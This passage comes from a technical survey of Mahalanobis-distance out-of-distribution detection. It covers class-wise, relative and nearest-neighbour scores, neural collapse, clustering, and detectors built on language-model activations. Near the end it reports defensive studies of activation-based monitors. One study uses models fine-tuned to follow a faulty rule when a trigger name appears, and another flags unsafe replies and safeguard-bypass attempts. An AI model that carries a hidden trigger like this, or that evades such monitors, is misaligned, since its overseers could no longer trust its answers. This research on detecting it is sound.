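Unequal covariances do more damage because they affect the ranking. Suppose half the classes have half the shared variance in every direction, and the rest have 1.5 times the shared variance. With 1,024 features, normal images then score about 512 in the tight classes and 1,536 in the loose ones. The threshold that accepts 95% of all normal images is about 1,620. It rejects 10% of the images from loose classes and practically none from tight ones. An OOD input near a tight class passes if it scores 1,200, although that score is about 30 standard deviations above the typical score for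 that class.

SwinV2-B shows signs of this. At the 95% threshold, the ImageNet test images that the class-wise score wrongly flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after normalisation. Müller and Hein compare these figures with an ideal of all 1,000, but with 50 test images per class, a uniform false-alarm rate of 5% would produce false alarms in only about 920 classes by chance. Since 728 is still well below 920, false alarms remained concentrated in some classes after normalisation.

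A single held-out threshold guarantees the average false-alarm rate but doesn't correct this imbalance. One remedy is to compute the p-value of Bates and colleagues separately for each predicted class, comparing a new input only with held-out images that the network assigned to the same class. This corrects for differences in overall size without estimating a covariance per class. Each class needs at least 19 held-out images for an input to be able to reach a p-value of 0.05.

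### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also drop the Gaussian model entirely. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the normalised feature vectors of the training images and scores a new input by its distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th closest one. This estimates density directly, because a large $r_k$ means that few training vectors lie nearby:

$$\log p(z)\approx-D\log r_k(z)+\text{constant}$$

The classes can have any shape, but the detector has to store the features of every training image. For ImageNet, with 768 features per image, that means nearly 1 billion numbers, compared with roughly 1 million for the class means and shared covariance.

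This flexibility doesn't improve detection on modern ImageNet networks. In Müller and Hein's tests, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, worse than the original class-wise score at 42.5%. The normalised class-wise score beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks. This is probably because ordinary distance gives no extra weight to directions in which the classes barely vary. Scaling by the covariance can therefore improve detection more than describing the shape of the features correctly.

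*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a Gaussian log-density to a nearest-neighbour score. The Gaussian is fitted without labels and on different features, namely the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. These features restore some of the information about magnitude that normalisation removes from the nearest-neighbour part. The table gives AUROC in per cent for an 18-layer ResNet.

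| Trained on | OOD sets | Gaussian part | Nearest neighbours | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |

The combination helps most on far OOD. On near OOD for CIFAR-100, the Gaussian part is so weak that adding it makes detection worse.

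### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, keep the Mahalanobis distance but change the covariance for every new input. They worry that unusual training images inflate the covariance in directions where OOD inputs also lie. After normalising the features, they take the part $z_r$ of the new vector $z$ that lies in the low-variance directions and compute

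$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}-z_r z_r^\top\right)^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

for each class. The score is the square root of the smallest result.

The stated aim is to make the distance more sensitive in the direction of the new input. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix shows a different effect. With $p=z_r^\top\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}z_r$, the corrected value equals

$$d_c^2(z)-\frac{\left(z_r^\top\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right)^2}{p-1}$$

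Guo and colleagues found that $p$ was always well above 1, so the correction reduces the distance. When $p$ is large, the result depends on the direction of $z_r$ but barely on its length. The method therefore works much like a second normalisation, applied to the low-variance directions.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, average AUROC over six OOD sets was 68.36% for the class-wise score, 84.43% for nearest neighbours and 87.43% for the corrected score. With a vision transformer, the class-wise and corrected scores both reached 94.27%, and nearest neighbours reached 92.60%. Much of the ResNet-50 gain comes from ordinary normalisation, since a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features already reached 82.49%. The ablation by Guo and colleagues omits Müller and Hein's method, which uses normalised features with the within-class covariance and no correction, so it can't be used to tell how much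 the correction adds to that simpler method.

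## How the network and its training change the result

Guo and colleagues found that the class-wise score and its corrected version were 19 points apart on a ResNet-50 but tied on a vision transformer. The ranking of the scores may therefore depend as much on the features as on the scores themselves. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing the class-wise and relative scores on the same networks before and after fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained network further on the task's labelled data.

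### Before and after fine-tuning

In the "before" columns, the network has not been trained on the task. It only supplies the features, and the detector uses the labels when it fits the Gaussians. Ren and colleagues used BERT, a language model, for the CLINC150 requests and, after pre-training it on DNA, for the bacterial sequences. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Network | Known data | OOD data | Class-wise, before | Relative, before | Class-wise, after | Relative, after |
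|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.88 | 89.73 | 99.87 | 98.82 |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.70 | 89.87 | 94.57 | 94.94 |
| BERT | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 75.48 | 91.98 | 97.92 | 97.62 |
| BERT | Genomics | Other bacteria | 48.46 | 60.36 | 55.87 | 72.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the relative score beats the class-wise score in every row, by 3 to 17 points. After fine-tuning, the two are within 1.4 points of each other in every row except genomics, and the class-wise score is ahead in three rows.

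Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help tell classes apart, which leaves less noise for the subtraction to cancel. The transformer has 768 features, so with 100 classes at least 669 directions still cancel out of the relative score. After fine-tuning, leaving these directions out lowered the result by about a point, which suggests that they had changed from mostly noise into a weak signal.

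The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, even using the highest softmax probability as the score gave 92.30% with the fine-tuned transformer, compared with 80.14% with the Wide ResNet that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch. Some of this gain may come from the pre-training data, which probably contained many pictures of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 subjects that were absent from fine-tuning.

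Genomics is the exception. Longer training hurt BERT's class-wise score there, as it did with the convolutional network. The score's AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when test accuracy was 83.97%, and ended at 55.87%. The peak is higher than the relative score's final AUROC of 72.04%, but identifying when to stop would require OOD sequences.

### The two scores across 22 vision networks

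Janiak and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale, with 22 pretrained vision networks, ImageNet as the known data and five OOD sets. Across the 12 ImageNet-trained networks in their main table, the class-wise and relative scores both average an FPR95 of 37.2%, and they differ by at most 2.7 points on any one network. The class-wise score's FPR95 varies much more between networks, from 25.3% to 45.7%.

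The class-wise and relative scores tie overall, but they differ slightly when near and far OOD are averaged separately. For normalised features, the slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* give an average FPR95 on far OOD of 20.6% for the class-wise score and 21.7% for the relative score. On near OOD, the class-wise score is slightly worse, at 59.0% against 57.8%.

The differences are larger for networks whose training did not end with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table compares some of these networks with closely related ones (FPR95 in per cent, lower is better).

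| Network | Labels used in training | Class-wise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21k | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| EVA02 | None | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21k | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2 | None | 33.8 | 41.4 |

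A final round of training on ImageNet lowers the class-wise score's FPR95 by 16 to 18 points for ViT-B and EVA02. The relative score gains two points on ViT-B and loses almost four on EVA02. Subtraction reduces average FPR95 from 48.1% to 39.0% across the five networks trained without ImageNet's own labels, and from 38.9% to 38.3% across the other 17.

The good relative scores of the ImageNet-21k networks call for some caution because those networks learned about 21,000 categories, which probably include some of the OOD classes. The gains also extend beyond near OOD. For EVA02 with ImageNet-21k labels, subtraction lowers FPR95 from 52.7% to 22.5% on OpenImage-O, but only from 80.5% to 75.1% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set.

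The feature spectra suggest why the scores converge. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to move the class means farther apart while leaving the spread within classes about the same. In the whitened coordinates used earlier, this raises $\beta$, the variance of the class means along a direction, which brings the relative score's weight $\beta/(1+\beta)$ closer to 1. If $\beta$ is large in every direction, which is possible with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the relative score is almost the same as the class-wise score.

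This doesn't explain why DINOv2, which was trained without labels, does much better with the class-wise score. On NINCO, subtraction raises its FPR95 from 42.4% to 57.7%. Subtraction has the opposite effect on EVA02 trained without labels, so knowing whether a network was trained with labels isn't enough to tell which score suits it.

### Which properties of the features matter to which score

Janiak and colleagues also looked for properties of the training features that predict detection performance. They computed 17 measures, most of them for each of three matrices: the within-class, between-class and overall covariance. One such measure is spectral entropy,

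$$H=-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the matrix's $i$-th eigenvector. The entropy is high when the variance is spread over many directions. Four equal variances give 1.39, while a spectrum with 97% of the variance in one direction and 1% in each of three others gives 0.17.

They then calculated rank correlations between these measures and detection performance across the networks:

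- The relative score's performance correlates strongly with measures of the within-class covariance, such as its entropy and how fast its eigenvalues fall.
- The single-Gaussian score's performance correlates mainly with measures of the overall and between-class covariance.
- The class-wise score's performance correlates moderately with measures of both kinds.

The single-Gaussian result is expected from its formula, since that score uses only the overall mean and covariance. The relative score also uses the overall covariance, so its link to the within-class covariance is more informative.

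The product of local dimension and within-class spectral slope predicted performance best. Janiak and colleagues also use this product to choose how strongly to rescale feature length. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.85 for the class-wise score, 0.74 for the single-Gaussian score and 0.72 for the relative score. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the product after trying many measures on about 20 networks, several of which are versions of one another.

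Janiak and colleagues show the single-Gaussian score's detection results only as plots. The score works well on some networks, including CLIP, which place OOD images far from the training data as a whole. Other networks depend heavily on the directions that separate classes, and fitting the Gaussian without labels hurts detection more on those networks.

### Neural collapse

Training a classifier long after it fits its training data has a characteristic effect on the features, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. *MahaVar* lists its four parts:

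1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance approaches zero.
2. The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. With $K$ classes, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The last layer's weight vectors point in the same directions as the centred class means.
4. The classifier in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

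Real networks usually show this effect only partially. The MahaVar paper reports it to some degree in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes. On average, a larger share of the feature vector lay in the subspace of the class means for known images than for OOD images.

Shrinking the spread within each class does not by itself make OOD detection with a shared covariance worse. If every deviation from a class mean halves, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ falls to a quarter of its value, so the average squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its class mean stays the same, while the squared distances between class means quadruple. An OOD input whose features stay where they were, well away from every class mean, then gets a score about four times as high. The score fails to rise only if the OOD input moves towards a class mean along with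 the inputs from known classes.

Tiny variances cause problems because the constant that the detector adds to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, to keep it invertible, can outweigh them. If the variance along a direction has fallen to 0.0000001 and the constant is 0.00001, the detector divides by their sum, which is almost entirely the constant. When this happens in most directions, the Mahalanobis distance turns into ordinary Euclidean distance.

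A more serious problem is that features may collapse for the training images but not for new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran reported this in 2022, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Collapse that is equally strong in all directions only rescales the scores, but uneven collapse makes the detector give too much weight to the directions that shrank most in training.

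Suppose that in 100 of 512 directions, new inputs of every kind have ten times the variance of the training data. Those directions then contribute about 1,000 to each new input's squared distance, and the standard deviation of the total rises from 32 to 144. If the positions of OOD inputs in the other directions add 100 to their squared distance, the AUROC for detecting them falls from about 98% to about 69%.

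This may have happened in genomics. As the convolutional network's class-wise AUROC fell, its accuracy rose from 88.59% to 99.96% on the training sequences, but by less than four points on new ones. Ren and colleagues didn't measure the collapse, so this explanation is a guess. Collapse would also explain why the relative score stayed stable, because with ten classes all but nine directions cancel in that score.

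### Adding the variance of the class distances

MahaVar uses the geometry of collapsed features to improve the class-wise score. An image from a known class should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its $K$ distances vary a lot. An OOD image is more often at a similar distance from many class means. MahaVar therefore subtracts the variance of the distances from the smallest one:

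$$\min_c d_c^2(z)-\alpha\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[d_c^2(z)\right]$$

Suppose there are ten classes and the squared distance between any two class means is 100. An input exactly at a class mean has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, so the variance of its squared distances is 900. An input equally far from all ten means has a variance of 0.

Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change their variance, so the quadratic term that all classes share drops out, as it does in the softmax. The variance then depends only on the directions in which the class means differ, which are the ones the relative score uses. Unlike the relative score, MahaVar also uses the other directions, through the nearest-class distance.

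The developers tested it on normalised features. The ImageNet results are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, and the CIFAR results are for a ResNet-18. AUROC is in per cent, averaged over all OOD sets.

| Trained on | Class-wise | Class-wise, normalised | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12 | 90.80 | 91.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 82.75 | 83.80 |
| ImageNet | 80.24 | 87.75 | 88.64 |

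Most of the improvement comes from normalisation. Without normalisation, adding the variance term raises the ImageNet average from 80.24% to 86.76%, so the two seem to correct partly the same problem. The variance alone reaches only 59.91%.

The gain over the normalised score is 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B and 0.3 points on ViT-B. The developers point out that ViT-B has 768 features, too few for 1,000 class means to lie at equal angles. The smaller gain on ViT-B fits the theory, but three networks are too few to confirm it. The developers chose $\alpha$ using OOD images, but a version that uses a ratio and no $\alpha$ did just as well on ResNet-50 (88.40% against 88.24%), so the gain probably doesn't come from tuning $\alpha$.

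### Forcing classes to be compact

*Don't Collapse Your Features* concludes that using CenterLoss to collapse the features further harms detection, even if partial collapse helps. CenterLoss is an extra training term that penalises the distance of each feature vector from its class centre. The test uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD sets are SVHN, 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and random noise.

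CenterLoss made the classes more compact, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%. But average AUROC fell from 94.83% to 93.66%, and AUROC was lower on all three OOD sets.

A difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence because the comparison used one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best run reached 94.48%. The final score also comes from a small network that combines the class-wise Mahalanobis distance with two other signals and was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and some random noise. The experiment therefore can't show how compactness affected the distance itself.

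The paper offers two explanations. The first is that CenterLoss squeezes the space between the classes, so OOD inputs can't lie as far from them. But the measured ratio shows the classes farther apart relative to their spread, and Mahalanobis distance depends on that relative separation. The second is that the covariance of very compact features becomes hard to invert reliably. This is more plausible, because the detector normalises the feature vectors to length 1 and adds 0.00001 to each variance. With 512 features, the average variance is at most 0.002, and the variance in the low-variance directions of a compact class could easily be below the added constant.

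However, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) varied the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the features less useful for new data, according to *A Systematic Analysis*.

### Comparing training methods

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* measures collapse in many networks and relates it to the ranking of 22 detection scores. The networks are VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch with three training methods, and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The experiments use four image datasets and five training runs per setting. The 22 scores include the class-wise score with and without normalisation, but not the relative or single-Gaussian score, so the study can't rank the Gaussian fits against each other.

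The transformers showed much less neural collapse than VGG-13. One measure of collapse is 0 when the last layer's weights match the centred class means perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. Fine-tuned transformers can therefore be good at OOD detection without being close to neural collapse.

The best scores also differed between networks. On VGG-13, logit-based scores did best for near OOD, while the leaders for far OOD included a score that compares a feature vector's direction with the class weight vectors. On the transformers, the leaders for far OOD included ViM and its residual. The class-wise score was rarely among the leaders on these small datasets, even after normalisation. On ImageNet networks, the normalised version was the best of the 22 scores in 34% of comparisons, more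 often than any other, and the original version was best in 6%.

Discarding the low-variance principal components before computing the class-wise score improved the score on VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons. So these components mostly added noise in the VGG-13 networks, although Kamoi and Kobayashi had found them useful on a ResNet.

Networks that differed more in eight measures of collapse also tended to differ more in how they ranked the scores. Comparing every pair of networks gave correlations between these differences of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the transformers. The correlation remained between 0.32 and 0.59 after controlling for accuracy, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the link.

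The training recipe can change how detectors rank even when the architecture stays the same. The study cites Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), who tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes and found that no detector was best for all of them.

Measures of collapse might therefore help someone choose a score without any OOD data. A predictor trained on the VGG-13 networks was used to pick a shortlist of scores for each ResNet-18 network in a set. The best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, closing 55% to 80% of the gap. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

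## Scoring inputs when there are no class labels

The class-wise and relative scores need a class label for every training input, and many datasets have none. The obvious substitute is a single Gaussian, which treats all the training data as one class. The class-wise and single-Gaussian distances are then identical, so the relative score is zero for every input. Improving on a single Gaussian therefore requires better features, a background Gaussian fitted to other data, or clusters used in place of the missing classes.

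### Defects in manufactured goods

A single Gaussian is most natural when the normal data are all of one kind. For example, a factory has many photographs of intact parts but few of broken ones, and intact parts of the same type look nearly alike. A Gaussian fitted to the intact parts avoids the problem that made the single Gaussian weak at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, where distant class means inflated the covariance.

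Rippel and colleagues ran their tests on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of objects and textures. They used an EfficientNet-B4 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, without training it further. For each category, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of images of defect-free examples at each of nine levels of the network. At the best level, which has 272 features, the Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 82.9% for Euclidean distance. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised the Euclidean result only to 85.1%, so most of the gain came from accounting for how the features vary together.

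They then kept only some of the principal components at that level:

| Components kept | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7 |
| Highest-variance, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4 |
| Highest-variance, holding 95% | 87.1 |
| Lowest-variance, holding 1% | 96.1 |
| Lowest-variance, holding 0.01% | 89.6 |

The last row uses fewer than 16 components on average. A defect seems to break regularities that all sound parts share, which is the kind of evidence Doorenbos and colleagues argue for. Rippel and colleagues add that a network trained only on sound parts would have trouble learning these features, because they hardly vary in its training data. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images of sound parts, reached at most 81.8%.

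Picking the best level required examples of defects. Summing the distances from all nine levels avoids that choice and still gave 95.2% when the fit included altered copies of the training images. This is close to the 96.3% that the same network reached after fine-tuning on labelled defects, although the Gaussian was fit without any defects.

But the low-variance directions make false alarms harder to control. When Rippel and colleagues used a smaller network and set the threshold from theory, the full Gaussian caught 80% of defects with a false alarm rate of 13.5%. Keeping only the highest-variance components, which together hold 99% of the variance, cut false alarms to 5.8% but also lowered detection to 66%.

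### Image features learned without labels

Many unlabelled image collections contain several kinds of object. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, asked whether a detector needs labels even to train the network. They used contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. They then scaled each feature vector to length 1 and fitted one Gaussian to the vectors from all the training images.

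For comparison, they trained the same ResNet-50 with labels and again scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance, using either the true classes or clusters and reporting whichever worked better. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Trained on | OOD set | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.5 | 93.8 |
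| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Texture | 82.9 | 98.8 |

This is impressive for a detector that uses no labels, but labels can still help. On the CIFAR-100 network trained with labels, the highest softmax probability detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 78.0%, well above both figures in the fourth row. The Mahalanobis distance on that network didn't capture this benefit. When Sehwag and colleagues added labels to the contrastive training, the Mahalanobis distance reached about 72% on that pair, and a softmax classifier on the same features reached 78.3%.

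The network trained without labels also did better on all six OOD sets when the training images came from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has larger images. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%. The extra data probably helped, but the test may be too easy because the CIFAR images had to be enlarged from 32 to 96 pixels a side, and a detector could respond to the resulting blur instead of the unfamiliar objects.

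For the CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the highest-variance components were the least useful for detection. Ren and colleagues had found the opposite in a network trained with labels on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The results may differ because contrastive training does not specifically encourage most of the variance to lie between classes, but swapping the datasets could also matter.

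The quality of the features also matters a lot. Changing only the temperature setting in contrastive training raised a smaller network's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.8% to 90.5% and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 66.7% to 89.5%.

### A background Gaussian from other data

Models that summarise or translate text don't sort whole inputs into a fixed set of classes. Their rough equivalent of the softmax baseline is perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. But a summariser trained on BBC articles had lower perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, giving an AUROC of 42.4%, and its whole summary of some CNN and Daily Mail articles was "All images are copyrighted."

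These figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, in which Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted the relative score to text. They average the encoder's final-layer vectors over all the words of an input into one feature vector. They fit one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and another to 10,000 documents from C4, a large crawl of the web. The score is the input's distance from the first Gaussian minus its distance from the second, so it is high when the input resembles general web text more than the training articles.

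In the original relative score, the background comes from the same data as the classes, and all directions in which the class means coincide cancel exactly. A background from other data breaks this. Suppose we rescale the features so that the training data have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and rotate the axes so that the background covariance is diagonal. If the background has mean $b$ and variance $v$ along an axis, that axis contributes

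$$x^2-\frac{(x-b)^2}{v}$$

to the score. This is zero for every $x$ only if $b=0$ and $v=1$, which separate datasets will almost never satisfy exactly. The table shows what happens to an input three standard deviations from the training mean:

| Background along this axis | Contribution at $x=3$ |
|---|---|
| Same as the training data ($b=0$, $v=1$) | 0 |
| More varied ($b=0$, $v=4$) | 6.75 |
| Less varied ($b=0$, $v=0.5$) | −9 |
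| Shifted ($b=2$, $v=1$) | 8 |

The case in the third row cannot occur with a pooled background, because the pooled variance is never smaller than the within-class variance. With an external background that varies less than the training data in some direction, an input can look more normal the farther it lies from the training data in that direction. This is a good reason to choose a broad background, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

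If $v=1$ along every axis, the squared terms cancel and the score becomes linear in the features. Ren and colleagues also tried logistic regression, trained to tell the two datasets apart, which gives a linear score too. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for scores computed from the input text. The first two rows are for the summariser and the rest are for an English–French translation model, whose background data was ParaCrawl, a set of translated sentences from the web.

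| OOD set | Single-Gaussian | Minus background | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 65.1 | 82.8 | 99.7 |
| Online dialogue (forumsum) | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Koran | 73.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| Software texts | 82.8 | 95.9 | 92.8 |
| Law | 51.1 | 38.9 | 48.5 |

Subtracting the background helped on 13 of the 14 OOD sets tested. The exception was law, where the AUROC fell below chance, meaning that legal text generally scored as more typical than held-out text from the training domain. Legal text shared many words and phrases with the training data. The model also translated it better than any other test set, so accepting it would have been right for someone who only wanted good translations.

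Replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4 as the background lowered the AUROC from 38.9% to 26.9% on law, but changed it by at most 5 points on the other eight sets.

Logistic regression was much better than the Gaussian score at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to casual dialogue. The Gaussian score placed other news between BBC articles and dialogue, which is useful for deciding which summaries to withhold because the summaries of other news were often acceptable. Human ratings of summaries had a rank correlation of 0.30 with perplexity alone and 0.42 with perplexity combined with a relative score computed from the output.

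The background can be more specific if a few examples of the OOD inputs are available. Sehwag and colleagues fitted it to five images from each CIFAR-10 class and ten altered copies of each image, using a shrunken covariance. This raised their CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 78.3%. Using 1,000 such images raised it to 89.4%, but that requires many examples of the classes the detector is meant to find.

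### Activations of large language models

A language model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer, and a detector can use them like any other features. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fits a Gaussian at every layer to find anomalous sentences. It defends the choice on the grounds that, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions. The Gaussian is therefore a reasonable default, but real activations can still be distributed very differently.

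Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested a single Gaussian as a detector of unsafe content in six language models. They recorded the activation at the last token of each reply and fitted the Gaussian to about 165,000 safe examples. The unsafe examples came from requests for harmful content, hateful text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 84.3% to 91.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe examples. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples had AUROCs of 97% to 99%, but its training data included the kinds of content used to test it.

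This kind of detector flags unfamiliar text, which is often harmless. Chen and colleagues tested their own cluster-based detector with a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text. It flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from two new sources, depending on the model. They don't report this figure for the single Gaussian, which may well have the same problem because it also measures only familiarity.

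*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) looked for unusual behaviour instead of unusual content. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted Gaussians to activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether distance from these Gaussians could pick out Bob-like prompts among harder questions with new names.

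The results depended heavily on the task and the model, and no detector worked everywhere. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic, while on other tasks with Llama the average AUROC was always below 80% and often near chance. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Adding more names made detection with Mistral harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. A good AUROC on such a test can therefore come from a superficial difference in the prompts.

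External backgrounds don't always help here either. In preliminary experiments by Johnston and colleagues, a simplified relative score did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance. But the average scores were 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama for a detector that also looked for directions in which the unlabelled test data varied more than the trusted data.

### When to cluster the features first

The centre of a single Gaussian can fall in an empty gap between groups of normal inputs. *Rainproof* (2022) raises this objection for text generation and shows a translation model whose encoder features form several groups. Fitting one Gaussian per class requires class labels, which are missing here, but an algorithm such as k-means can supply substitutes by dividing the training features into a chosen number of groups around nearby centres.

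Any of the earlier scores can then use the cluster assignments as labels. The relative score's exact cancellation still holds, because the overall covariance is the sum of a within-group and a between-group part however we divide the data. With $m$ clusters, at most $m-1$ directions remain after it.

Whether using more clusters helps depends on the features. Sehwag and colleagues found that more clusters improved detection in the first three blocks of their contrastive network but made it worse in the last block, which gave the best results overall, so they used one cluster. More clusters helped on the network trained with labels, probably because that training had already grouped the images.

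Part of the decline in the last block may come from estimation error, since each cluster has its own covariance to estimate. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If 50,000 images are split into ten equal clusters, the earlier formula gives a gap between normal and shifted inputs, relative to the noise, that is 77% of its ideal size, compared with 98% for one cluster. Clustering does less harm in earlier blocks because they have fewer features. Sharing one covariance across all clusters would also reduce the error.

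Chen and colleagues compared the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, which fits the clusters and their densities together (AUROC in per cent):

| Language model | Single-Gaussian | Mixture | Clusters in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 10 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 91.3 | 90.6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.4 | 94.2 | 100 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 84.3 | 92.5 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.1 | 86.1 | 100 |
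| Qwen2 1.5B | 75.6 | 78.0 | 50 |

The mixture does better than the single Gaussian on three models and worse on the other three. The mixture ignores correlations between features within each cluster, whereas the single Gaussian has a full covariance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples.

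Without such examples, the usual alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, which *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses for a mixture fitted to safe text alone. It picks the number of clusters with the lowest value of

$$k\ln n-2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of training inputs and $L$ the likelihood of the training data. With 512 features and 50,000 inputs, one more cluster with a full covariance adds 131,841 parameters. It has to raise the average log-density by about 14 per input to be worth adding. If the cluster ignores correlations, it adds only 1,025 parameters and has to raise the log-density by about 0.11. *Trust The Typical* avoids the problem of many dimensions by fitting the mixture to a few statistics about each text's neighbours instead of the raw features.

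The criterion measures how well the mixture fits normal data, and a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection. Clustering is most likely to be worth the extra choice it requires when the normal data form clearly separate groups, each with many more examples than there are features. For contrastive image features or photographs of a single product, one Gaussian is the better starting point.
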